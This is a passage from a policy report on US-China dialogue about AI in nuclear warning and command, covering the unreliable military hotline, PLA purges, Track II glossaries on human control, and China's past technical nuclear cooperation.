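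### The telephone that China does not always answer

If warning software behaved strangely, specialists would want to contact each other at once. The record of the existing military hotline is discouraging.

China and the United States agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence establishments. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in its airspace, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use the link, but Beijing refused the call. China's Defence Ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) says the Americans had thought the link existed for just this kind of incident.

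Other American calls also went unanswered or were answered late. Austin and General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's call for several days. After a mid-air collision in 2001, China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.

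Freeman and McFarland do find that the link worked once, in autumn 2020, when Milley used it to assure the Chinese that Trump was not about to start a crisis before the election. They suggest that Beijing welcomed the contact because it thought American military action might be imminent, which it did not think during the balloon incident. If they are right, China might also answer a call about a possible nuclear attack, though the caller would need an answer before a missile landed, a deadline Milley did not face.

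Beijing doesn't share Washington's view of what hotlines are for. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders think such mechanisms make the United States bolder near China's coast, and that Chinese strategists see crises partly as chances to gain leverage. Rank is also an obstacle, because a junior official who spoke directly to a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. Officials therefore wait for the leadership to agree on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Pacific Forum (2022) reports that even senior PLA leaders have to wait for the Party to approve their talking points.

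The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based largely on more than 15 years of simulations and discussions with Chinese participants, describes how a report of an incident would likely reach China's leaders. It would go from the front line to a theatre command, then to the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation, and then to a Party commission on foreign affairs that Xi chairs. Leaders then try to settle who is to blame and whether the event was an accident before they contact Washington. Americans tend to mistake the delay for hostility. The manual also gives some reasons to think the process is now faster, including live video from the scene and ways for urgent intelligence to skip levels.

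This means specialists in nuclear warning would have to do most of their work in advance. An American officer puzzled by a signal can't count on a Chinese engineer to explain it in time, but the two sides could have discussed months earlier what a sensor fault or a routine test looks like. The new AI incident channel will have the same weakness as the hotline unless its Chinese staff can reply without waiting for the leadership.

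A written channel might help. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only line on which the recipient could confirm receipt without formally replying. Even an unanswered warning that a test missile had gone off course would be useful if the other side believed it. But the Washington Times (2020) reported fears among American officials that a new crisis line could become a tool of deception.

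### What the purges have changed

More than 100 senior PLA officers have lost their posts or disappeared from view since 2022, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*. This has reduced the PLA's high-level diplomacy. Saunders and King's *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026) reports that PLA leaders held 86 senior-level meetings with foreign counterparts in 2024 and 53 in 2025, and that their overseas meetings fell from 43 to 18.

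They think the purges are almost certainly the cause. Officers under investigation usually can't travel abroad or meet foreigners, and by 2025 Dong was the only officer generally available who had the rank to meet foreign ministers. Even Dong met no foreign counterparts from January to March that year, amid reports of a corruption investigation. But the damage took time to appear. When Li Shangfu lost the post of defence minister in 2023, the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission took over and held 22 meetings in four months. Two years later neither was available to do that, because one had been expelled from the Party and the other, Zhang Youxia, was probably under investigation.

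Washington lost its best-known contact on the commission when Zhang fell from power. Jake Sullivan, who met him in Beijing in August 2024, was the last senior American official known to have done so. How much the loss mattered is debatable, since Martina and colleagues also quote specialists who found such meetings scripted or perfunctory.

Working-level contacts with the United States have continued. A group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, who oversees China policy in the Pentagon's policy office, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Later that month the two militaries held maritime safety talks in Shanghai and agreed on an agenda for a 2027 meeting, according to Global Times' *China,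 US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

The purges have reduced meetings among senior leaders, but colonels and civilian officials still meet. Neither November readout mentions AI or nuclear weapons. Carras and Wang both work in policy and liaison, so they would be well placed to arrange a technical meeting but would need to bring someone else to explain a warning system.

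### What stands in the way in Washington

American governments have also cut off or limited contacts. Washington suspended military ties after the Tiananmen killings in 1989 and resumed them in 1993, as Kan recounts in *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2013). After the 2001 collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted exchanges and approved them case by case, and defence consultations did not resume until late 2002. The AI channel that began in Geneva lapsed when the administration changed in 2025. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether to prepare for meetings that the next American administration may drop. Freeman and McFarland propose a non-political coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on after elections.

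Congress also created a legal obstacle in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, which restricted contacts that would give the PLA "inappropriate exposure" to 12 kinds of military activity, including nuclear operations and surveillance. Zhou (2015), then a fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, complains in *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military* that the Pentagon waives the restrictions when it wants to learn about Chinese nuclear forces and cites them when it wants to keep its own activities private. Zhou adds that PLA officers can embarrass the Americans by replying that nuclear talks are "inappropriate" under American law.

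The act would not obviously prevent officers from discussing what "human control" means, because a definition reveals nothing about operations. Demonstrating warning software would be much harder to justify. The act matters less for a meeting between diplomats because it concerns the PLA, but diplomats know less about the systems.

The US Energy Department has to train anyone who takes part in a laboratory exchange to protect secrets and recognise espionage, according to PolicyRisk's *Protection of Classified Information During Laboratory-to-laboratory Exchanges*. This slows exchanges but doesn't forbid them. Some Chinese AI institutes are politically awkward to invite, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US Commerce Department put on an export blacklist in March 2025. Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to assess its safety, but MacCarthy and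 Schonander want access to the leading American models left off the agenda because it is politically impossible in Washington.

The fear behind these restrictions is old. At a panel published as the Heritage Foundation's *Proper Scope, Purpose, and Utility of U.S. Relations China's Military*, one speaker described a 1990s programme on air traffic control. The speaker was sure that the Chinese military had exploited American companies' hopes of business in China to get access to matters directly related to fighting wars. This was one critic's account, but a visit by Chinese specialists to discuss missile warning would raise the same suspicion, with more at stake.

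Finally, the United States doesn't want limits on its own AI, and Trump has rejected global regulation. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep bargaining out of the dialogue. Each side would describe its methods, without aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who takes a different view and would accept "modest constraints" on American AI in return for constraints on China's. An exchange without bargaining is easier for Washington to accept, but it offers Beijing nothing on the American missile-tracking and missile-defence programmes that worry it most.

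### What a meeting of specialists avoids

A meeting of specialists avoids several of these obstacles. It doesn't need Dong or a member of the Central Military Commission, so the shortage of senior officers matters less. It also doesn't require anyone to accept a limit on AI. The slow hotline isn't a problem for a meeting planned months ahead. An agreed schedule with the same experts each year might survive a change of government better than a dialogue that depends on one cabinet secretary.

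PLA specialists would need the leadership's approval to take part, and agreement between presidents doesn't guarantee it. In 2007 a Pentagon official told Congress that the PLA had not responded to a 2006 summit agreement to discuss nuclear arms, as Kan records. In November 2024, within days of Xi's agreement with Biden in Lima, China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, as Robertson reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024).

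Secrecy is a bigger problem at this level, because an engineer who works on a warning system knows far more worth stealing than a diplomat does. According to Saunders and King, PLA rules also allow officers outside foreign-affairs posts only one trip abroad a year, so a Rocket Force engineer could not easily attend a regular series of meetings unless China hosted some of them.

Some people in the PLA can already travel and talk with fewer of these constraints. In 2025 and 2026, scholars from its National Defense University led its delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual security conference in Singapore, in place of the defence minister. Foreign governments rightly saw this as a downgrade for high-level diplomacy, but military scholars may be the most knowledgeable people Beijing would be willing to send to a first conversation about false alarms and human control.

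## What have unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts achieved?

Chinese scholars and retired officers have met unofficially with Americans for years to discuss AI, nuclear weapons or both. People involved in the best-known dialogue on AI link their work to the sentence on human control that Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima. If they are right, unofficial talks are a practical way to get further commitments from Beijing.

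### Brookings and Tsinghua

In July 2019 Tsinghua University in Beijing hosted a conference session on AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, then proposed a dialogue with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled the proposal at Brookings' webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025). The first round took place in October 2019. By February 2026 there had been 14 rounds, usually in third countries, with video meetings during the pandemic.

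Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, leads the American team. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists a Chinese team made up mostly of university scholars, including Wu Riqiang, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, who have all written about threats to China's second strike. It also mentions two retired senior colonels and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

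Chris Meserole, one of the American founders, told the webinar that the teams came to trust each other partly because they published nothing for the first few years and had dinner together. They also exchanged memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought the most valuable ones were about how AI fails. A military that believes its rival is ignoring these failures has a reason to neglect safety too, for fear of falling behind. Each team could see from the memos that the other understood the problem.

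Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which players could not tell whether China or the United States had caused an accident. An early scenario involved AI and nuclear use, and the teams were able to discuss it. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and worked through an AI error that threatened to escalate a conventional war. The Chinese team also wrote scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what worried it most. The organisers have published very little about how the games went, so outsiders can't learn from them how Chinese experts would handle a false missile alarm.

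### Two glossaries

The teams also found that they lacked shared definitions. CISS proposed 64 glossary terms and Brookings proposed 42, with 25 on both lists. In September 2023 they still planned to publish a joint glossary, according to CISS (2023), but in August 2024 each team published its own. Brookings presents this as a choice to compare definitions rather than settle for a vague common one. Publishing separately was also easier, since neither side had to accept the other's wording. The teams have since added terms about AI risk.

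The American and Chinese glossaries both define "meaningful human control." Under the American definition, published by Brookings (2024), operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and have enough information to be sure the action is lawful. The weapon's designers must also have tested it, and the operators must have been properly trained. Under the Chinese definition, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), humans confirm what the system does at critical points, such as verifying a target and executing a strike, instead of relying only on the machine's judgment.

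If an officer sees an alert with a high confidence score, has no access to the radar data behind it, and presses "confirm", the Chinese definition is arguably satisfied because a human has confirmed the alert. The American definition is not, because the officer didn't have enough information to judge. But the American definition is looser in one respect, because it does not list the points at which a human must step in. A well-informed commander could approve a mission once and leave the weapon to choose its targets. Two governments could therefore both promise meaningful human control of nuclear warning and train their officers quite differently.

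The gap may be smaller than these two entries suggest. Under "controllability", the Chinese team wrote that humans should be able to supervise, evaluate and stop an AI system, which is closer to the American idea. Both teams wrote about weapons, so their definitions don't readily apply to a warning system. The Chinese team also noted that the phrase is "not an official military term". That is roughly true in Washington too, where the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons uses the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the American team took its definition from two scholars.

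A later pair of definitions has a more immediate use. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) defines an AI system as out of control if it fails to work towards the goals humans intended, or if humans can't effectively oversee it. The American definition covers only cases in which humans can't direct or oversee the system. If warning software mistook a test for an attack and officers overruled it, the error might count as a loss of control in Beijing but not in Washington. The two governments would need to resolve this difference to use their new incident channel for such errors.

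The dialogue has also produced a joint publication. In it, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* suggests ways to rank the possible causes of a military crisis set off by AI. Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, each wrote a reply. Kahl proposes adding to Lima a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3. Sun Chenghao argues that nuclear command must keep a human in the loop or in a supervising role, but warns that in many systems this person only gives formal approval. On this point Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, is closer to the American definition of human control than to the one in the Chinese glossary.

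### Did the dialogue lead to Lima?

The timing supports the participants' account. In April 2024, seven months before the presidents met in Lima, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams thought humans must "maintain control over" any final decision on nuclear use and take responsibility for it. The presidents' sentence is very similar, and it too covers only the decision itself. The Chinese government had not yet said this in public, so the Chinese experts were at least ahead of its public position.

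At the webinar, Kahl said that the agreement had emerged in the dialogue and that the presidents had endorsed the same principle, but he did not say that one had caused the other. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary. The glossary is unlikely to be the source, since neither of the glossaries published in August 2024 has an entry on nuclear command or nuclear use, and the teams had agreed on the principle months earlier.

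No serving official of either government seems to have publicly credited the dialogue. American officials had other reasons to propose the sentence. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that AI and nuclear weapons could be a key point of agreement. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that in October 2024 the Biden administration barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures. Biden was about to leave office and probably wanted a result, and Xi gave up little by making the promise.

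Similar wording is weak evidence in any case, because there are few ways to say that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. There was a comparable overlap in 2026, when Bessent said the official dialogue aimed to keep powerful AI away from non-state actors. Six months earlier, in November 2025, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had run an exercise in Dubai on threats from such groups, according to CISS (2025). But almost everyone who works on AI security worries about such threats, so Bessent did not necessarily get the idea from Dubai.

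The dialogue may well have contributed modestly to the sentence agreed at Lima. It gave American officials reason to think that well-connected Chinese scholars could accept the wording, and so that it was worth raising with Xi. Showing that the dialogue played a larger role would require an account from someone who negotiated the text, and none seems to be public.

### The nuclear dialogue that resumed in 2024

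An older unofficial dialogue dealt with nuclear weapons directly. It ran for much of two decades before stalling in 2019, after the first Trump administration withdrew its funding. It resumed in March 2024 with a two-day meeting in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024). About half a dozen Americans, including former officials, met with Chinese scholars and analysts, several of them former PLA officers.

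The Americans were worried that China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates said that China would not make nuclear threats over the island, explaining that they were convinced it could win a conventional war there. That explanation is less reassuring than the promise itself, because the Americans had asked what would happen if China was losing. Five months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China would consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat threatened Communist Party rule.

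The delegates' promise amounts to applying a policy of no first use to Taiwan, though Reuters does not report that they discussed that policy by name. The promise evidently did not settle the matter for Americans. Peach writes that American participants in another unofficial dialogue, in July 2025, were still unsure whether China would keep to its existing nuclear policy as its forces grew.

David Santoro, who organised the American side in March 2024, described "frustrations" on both sides but said the delegations saw reason to continue. The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part. A spokesperson said such talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace official ones, which need people who can speak with authority on matters that China divides among separate parts of its government. William Alberque, an outside analyst, thought it important to keep talking to China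 about nuclear weapons "with absolutely no expectations".

### Other meetings on AI and nuclear weapons

Reuters does not mention AI in its account of the Shanghai meeting, but the agenda of a more recent dialogue included the effect of AI on nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), a foundation that supported the event. China's Grandview Institute and Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation, hosted the dialogue in Beijing in December 2025. Participants included James Ellis, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Sun Xiangli, who works at a strategic studies centre within China's nuclear weapons laboratory.

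Those two are closer than most participants in unofficial talks to the kind of people a technical meeting would need. But Ellis left Strategic Command in 2004, long before the current generation of AI, and a strategist at a weapons laboratory may know little about warning software. The public summary contains no findings on AI. It records general agreement that the two countries should keep talking and look into a wider dialogue among the P5.

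According to CISS (2026), the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed AI and nuclear weapons again in Dubai, taking Lima as their starting point, and discussed AI's effect on nuclear and biological security in Munich in February 2026. Published accounts cover each discussion in about a sentence. Other unofficial meetings had broader subjects. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Shanahan, the retired American general, took part in a separate US-China dialogue on AI in Thailand. CISS held four meetings with Europeans in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026).

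### Are they worth the effort?

Because so little is on record, outsiders can't easily tell whether Chinese participants are giving their own views or their government's. The Chinese statement on Taiwan could have been either. When a journalist asked the webinar panel how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, Schneider replied that nobody there could speak for either military, and added that the United States had published its policies while China had yet to publish comparable ones.

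Serving officers rarely take part in these dialogues. The closest the Brookings dialogue seems to have come to including any was two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, who were in the Chinese glossary group. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, most participants in unofficial talks on AI have foreign-policy or military backgrounds, and too few are scientists or come from industry.

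Funding is another weakness, as the nuclear dialogue's experience in 2019 showed. The Brookings dialogue has relied on two private donors, Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute. That protects it from a change of administration but leaves it dependent on the donors' continued interest. The US government still funds some unofficial work. The State Department's arms control bureau paid for Su and Yuan's collection of Chinese writing on AI and nuclear command, according to the European Leadership Network (2023).

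David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings dialogue, answers the sceptics in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He argues that officials rarely have time to spend 100 hours on one subject, and that experts can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown. Ryan Hass, another participant, says that progress is "jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances.

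Hass also calls the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 "shambolic", because the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Better preparation would have helped, and unofficial teams could provide it. But the Brookings dialogue had already been running for more than four years on much the same subject, and it had not given the two governments a shared understanding of the agenda, even though Brookings had just written that official and unofficial talks could inform each other.

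The argument that unofficial dialogues maintained contact between the two countries is stronger. The official AI channel lapsed in 2025, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in February and November of that year and again in February 2026. When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks, both countries had people who knew each other and had already argued over definitions.

If the presidents want to go beyond Lima, they also have draft language in Kahl's pledge on NC3, although neither Chinese author takes it up in the joint publication. Sun Chenghao has since written in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic. Sun would rather examine nuclear decisions step by step and look for red lines that both countries can accept. But on military matters,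 Sun advises the two governments to build on the principle they already share and not to rush into technical cooperation, and would leave scholars and retired officers to continue discussing the risks for now.

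## Has China joined technical work on nuclear matters before?

China has taken part in technical work on nuclear matters for decades, sometimes through the scientists who designed its warheads. It has led the writing of a glossary, supplied data for detecting nuclear tests and shown Americans around its weapons laboratories. It has also turned down projects that looked harmless. None of this work concerned AI and very little of it concerned nuclear command, but it shows what China has agreed to when specialists met.

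### A glossary in four languages

The P5 agreed at a London conference in 2009 to write a common glossary of nuclear terms, and China took charge of it. In 2008, a group of Chinese scientists and the US National Academies had already published a Chinese-English glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The Academies say that glossary led to the P5 project.

The five governments published the first edition of a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, with China coordinating. They prepared a second edition for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after three meetings in Beijing and one in London. That edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), states in its foreword that it has no legal status and commits no country to any position.

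China got a visible leading role in the glossary and gave up little for it. Hoell and Persbo (2020) report in *Overcoming disunity* that China wanted a long document to show how much progress the P5 had made. Some states without nuclear weapons were unimpressed by the first edition because it borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. P5 officials replied that adopting existing definitions reaffirmed earlier work.

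Experts defining terms for AI in NC3 would have much less existing work to borrow from. The unofficial Brookings and Tsinghua teams ended up publishing separate glossaries of AI terms. The P5 have also avoided the subject of command so far, and none of the seven chapters in the 2022 edition of their glossary covers warning or command systems. But the five did define "de-target" as not aiming missiles at any state's territory in peacetime, even though outsiders can't check whether a state has done so. The difficulty of verifying "human control" therefore need not prevent the same governments from defining it.

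### The seismologists

The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, has had a Group of Scientific Experts since 1976, according to *GSETT 3*, a journal paper on the group's third trial. The comprehensive test ban treaty opened for signature 20 years later. The group's seismologists worked on how countries could pool data to detect seismic events and distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes and mine blasts. That problem is somewhat like distinguishing a missile attack from a space launch.

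The group tested its ideas with real data. In its second trial, which it agreed on in 1987, countries exchanged measurements and full recordings of ground movements. A report to the Conference on Disarmament lists China among the countries that presented national research. The third trial involved 60 countries and tested concepts for the treaty's future monitoring network, according to a Conference on Disarmament summary. China began contributing supplementary data during that trial.

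China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened, but has not ratified it. Eleven of the 337 stations planned for the treaty's monitoring network are in China, according to the CTBTO, which runs the network. China has been slow to finish its stations. Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) reports that certification of two auxiliary seismic stations was only starting in October 2025.

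Still, China has continued this work during bad periods in its relations with Washington. In October 2024, three months after China suspended arms control consultations with the United States, its Foreign Ministry co-organised a workshop in Beijing on monitoring the test ban. Nearly 100 experts from more than 60 countries attended, according to the ministry's *2024 National Data Center Workshop Opens in Beijing* (2024).

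China gains training and access to data from the rest of the network. Its seismologists also had civilian reasons to take part. One who worked on the second and third trials helped run research for a seismograph network that China operated with the United States, according to the Institute of Earthquake Forecasting's *Scientific Advisors*. Missile warning has no comparable civilian science, and there is far less open data on missile attacks than on earthquakes.

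China has refused to share some seismic data, though. In 1996 American laboratories proposed analysing signals from mining in both countries, to help the monitoring network recognise them. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, reports that two Chinese institutes declined. China's nuclear weapons academy considered the work outside its scope. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had conducted China's nuclear tests, feared the data would help others calculate how powerful those tests had been. A mine blast of known size presumably shows how well the local rock carries tremors, which would help others estimate the power of past tests from old recordings.

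China objected that the proposed experiment could expose a secret, even though it was reciprocal, used no weapons data and supported a treaty that China was about to sign. Specialists who wanted to compare how warning software handles ordinary rocket launches could face the same objection, because seemingly harmless data can reveal how good a sensor is.

### The weapons laboratories

The closest contacts were between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, tells their history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). The contacts began in 1978, when Los Alamos received a Chinese scientific delegation. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, walked through the tunnels at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and took rock samples home for analysis.

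The Chinese hosts asked Agnew for American help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone without the right code from detonating a weapon. The US Energy Department refused, arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This request is the nearest precedent for technical cooperation on nuclear command, since such locks help NC3 to block unauthorised use. The account relies on Agnew's recollection, but Hecker also reports that Chinese weapons scientists were still interested in cooperating on weapons safety and security in 1994.

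In July 1994, the State Department authorised a formal exchange programme between three American weapons laboratories and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. Joint projects began in 1997. The main one was a demonstration near Beijing in mid-1998 of ways to guard and track nuclear material. As Prindle describes the plan, China would supply the building, the material and the measuring equipment, while the Americans would supply sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. No American money went to China.

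Both groups of scientists stressed that they were unofficial, although their governments supervised them closely. In 1994 Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged many of the contacts, advised Hecker to come either as a scientist and deal with the academy, or as an official and deal with the military's science commission, with "no mixing". This advice conflicts with the recent American proposal to combine senior officials and technical experts in one delegation for the AI talks. But it may be out of date, because in 2004 the academy's former head, Hu Side, told Hecker that officials would have a key role in any new cooperation.

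Each side learned a good deal. What Americans saw of the tunnels at Lop Nur later helped the United States estimate the power of China's tests more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association. The Northwest Institute therefore had reason to worry. Hecker thinks the Chinese mostly wanted to learn how American laboratories organised research, rather than to obtain particular designs. The Chinese were not entirely open, and the academy conducted a nuclear test during Hecker's visit in October 1994 without his knowing at the time.

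A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox effectively ended the programme when it published its report on 25 May 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. It also alleged that laboratory visits helped China target American weapons scientists. Beijing denied any nuclear espionage. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that the laboratories had recognised the risk from the start and taken steps to manage it, which the committee did not discuss.

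Di Capua worked at one of the laboratories and Hecker had run another, so neither is a neutral judge. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably helped its weapons programme, but it also urged Washington not to abandon scientific contacts. The evidence that China stole warhead secrets is much stronger than the evidence that it used the exchanges to do so.

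China formally broke off contact with the laboratories. When American officials tried to revive the programme, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the laboratories, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Hu told Hecker that the Cox Report had damaged Qian and Hu personally, as well as the academy. Many people in China believed the report and concluded that their own nuclear pioneers had relied on stolen work.

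The programme never resumed, even though officials on both sides wanted it to. An exchange on warning software would be just as vulnerable to a spy scandal, and probably more so, because AI is now a subject of espionage fears. China is not opposed to such exchanges in principle, since its academy has kept up scientific cooperation with Russia's weapons laboratories since the early 1990s.

### What continued without the weapons laboratories

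After the Cox Report, China restricted official work with the American laboratories mostly to its civilian nuclear institutes, and this cooperation went well. Its largest result was a nuclear security centre in Beijing, which opened on 18 March 2016. Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* dates the two governments' memorandum on the centre to 2010, while Marlow, Giaquinto and colleagues date it to 2011.

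China paid 65 per cent of the centre's cost and the United States 35 per cent, according to China Daily (2016). The United States supplied equipment, and China runs the centre, which can train about 2,000 people a year in protecting nuclear material. The arrangement gave China a modern facility and the United States some assurance that Chinese nuclear material would be harder to steal.

The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* noted that the two countries were cooperating on nuclear security in every area except the military, which arguably mattered most. Hecker believes that better practices spread from civilian institutes to the weapons complex, but admits that Americans can't tell how far. A joint centre for testing AI would probably have the same limit, because engineers could compare commercial models there for years without learning anything about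 the software in a command post.

Stanford University could still work with some of the Chinese weapons scientists whom the American weapons laboratories could no longer meet. Hecker moved there in 2005 and organised workshops with them on nuclear terrorism, tracing nuclear material to its source, and North Korea's weapons. At first the Chinese participants regarded nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and it took several visits to persuade them otherwise. After 2013 China severely restricted their foreign travel, so the seminars took place in China.

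### Launch notifications with Russia

Of China's earlier technical work on nuclear matters, its agreement with Russia on missile launches is the most relevant to false warnings. The two governments signed it on 13 October 2009. It covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres that either country launches towards the other, as well as all space launches. In December 2020 their defence ministers extended it by ten years, according to China's State Council.

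According to the Arms Control Association, the agreement, like earlier American-Soviet ones, is apparently meant to prevent an accidental nuclear exchange. China benefits directly because each side is less likely to misread the other's tests. In return, China must regularly give a foreign military advance notice of some of its tests, which it has not agreed to do for the United States. The notices cover only upcoming launches, not the sender's warning software.

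### Where China stayed out

In December 2014 the United States launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which studies how inspectors could confirm that a state has dismantled its warheads. China and Russia observed its first phase, from 2015 to 2017, but did not join the second, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023). In 2021, after China had left, members simulated the removal of a warhead from a road-mobile missile. China relies on such missiles to survive an attack, so attending the exercise would have been sensitive for its officers.

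In *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), the Foreign Ministry points out that Chinese experts took part in two UN groups on the same subject. The subject alone therefore does not explain China's absence. The ministry would support a new group of technical experts if the group worked under the Conference on Disarmament, decided by consensus and began with the easier tasks. It also insists that states should not develop verification methods apart from specific treaties or write templates for future treaties.

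China was more flexible in the past, when it joined the seismologists in testing monitoring methods well before there was a treaty to monitor. But that work took place under the Conference on Disarmament, while the verification partnership began as an American project. That difference probably mattered, though the seismologists also asked for less sensitive information than warhead inspectors would need.

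A P5 project on nuclear weapons safety also failed. At the group's 2009 conference in London, Britain, France and the United States agreed on a joint response to accidents involving nuclear weapons, but China and Russia "did not feel in a position to agree", according to the think tank BASIC (2018), which found no sign of later work on the idea. China was willing to support a glossary of nuclear terms at the same conference.

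### What the successful cases share

| Work | China's position | What China had to reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 glossary | Leader | Nothing about its forces | Two editions |
| Test-ban monitoring | One of many equals | Seismic and other monitoring data | Continues |
| Weapons laboratory exchanges | Formally equal, with less experience | Scientists and some sites | Ended in 1999 |
| Nuclear security centre | Owner and host | Civilian practices | Opened in 2016 |
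| Launch notices with Russia | Equal | Some launches in advance | Extended to 2030 |
| Mining signals, 1996 | Equal | Possibly the power of past tests | Declined |
| Weapons accident response, 2009 | One of five | Unclear, perhaps details of weapons | Did not agree |
| Verification partnership | Observer of an American project | Little at first | Left after the first phase |

The successes suggest that China joins technical work when it leads or is treated as an equal, when the subject is civilian or about safety, and when it can keep its forces secret. Shared vocabulary also helps, and sometimes developing it is the whole project. But these conditions are not equally important. China did not join the accident plan even though it concerned safety, and the experiment with mining signals failed even though China was treated as an equal. China has renewed the launch notices, although they are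 military and disclose something about its forces.

The laboratory exchanges are the hardest case to explain. China opened some of its most secret sites to a rival, and let in people it knew were connected with American intelligence. Hecker attributes this partly to the reform policy of the time, when China was eager to learn from abroad. China also had much more to learn then than it does now. In almost every successful case, it gained something it could not easily get alone, whether scientific experience, equipment, data from other countries or warning of a launch.

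That incentive is weaker in AI, where China is one of the two leading powers, although it still can't learn by itself how Americans would react to a Chinese test. Judging by the precedents, a glossary or an exchange on safety methods looks realistic, especially if China helps to lead it. A tour of a command post seems less likely, because the closest parallels date from when China was poorer, more open and further behind.

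### Where the Cold War comparison fails

Washington and Moscow exchanged sensitive information even while they were rivals. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan treats the new AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures and looks to the Cold War for guidance, but warns that both the politics and the technology are different now.

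The Americans and Soviets built up their exchanges of missile information over many years. In 1971 they agreed to announce missile tests that would go beyond their own borders. They set up risk reduction centres in 1987 and in 1988 began using them to announce all launches of long-range missiles. A later treaty added technical data from the missiles' flights. By then officials had long experience with these exchanges, whereas China and the United States have held one formal consultation on nuclear arms control, in 2023.

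The two superpowers also had arsenals of similar size and comparable experience, so each could expect to learn about as much as it revealed. Hecker found that American laboratories worked with Russian ones as peers, but China had far less experience of nuclear testing than either country. A country with a small force may give up more of its protection than one with a large force by sharing the same facts.

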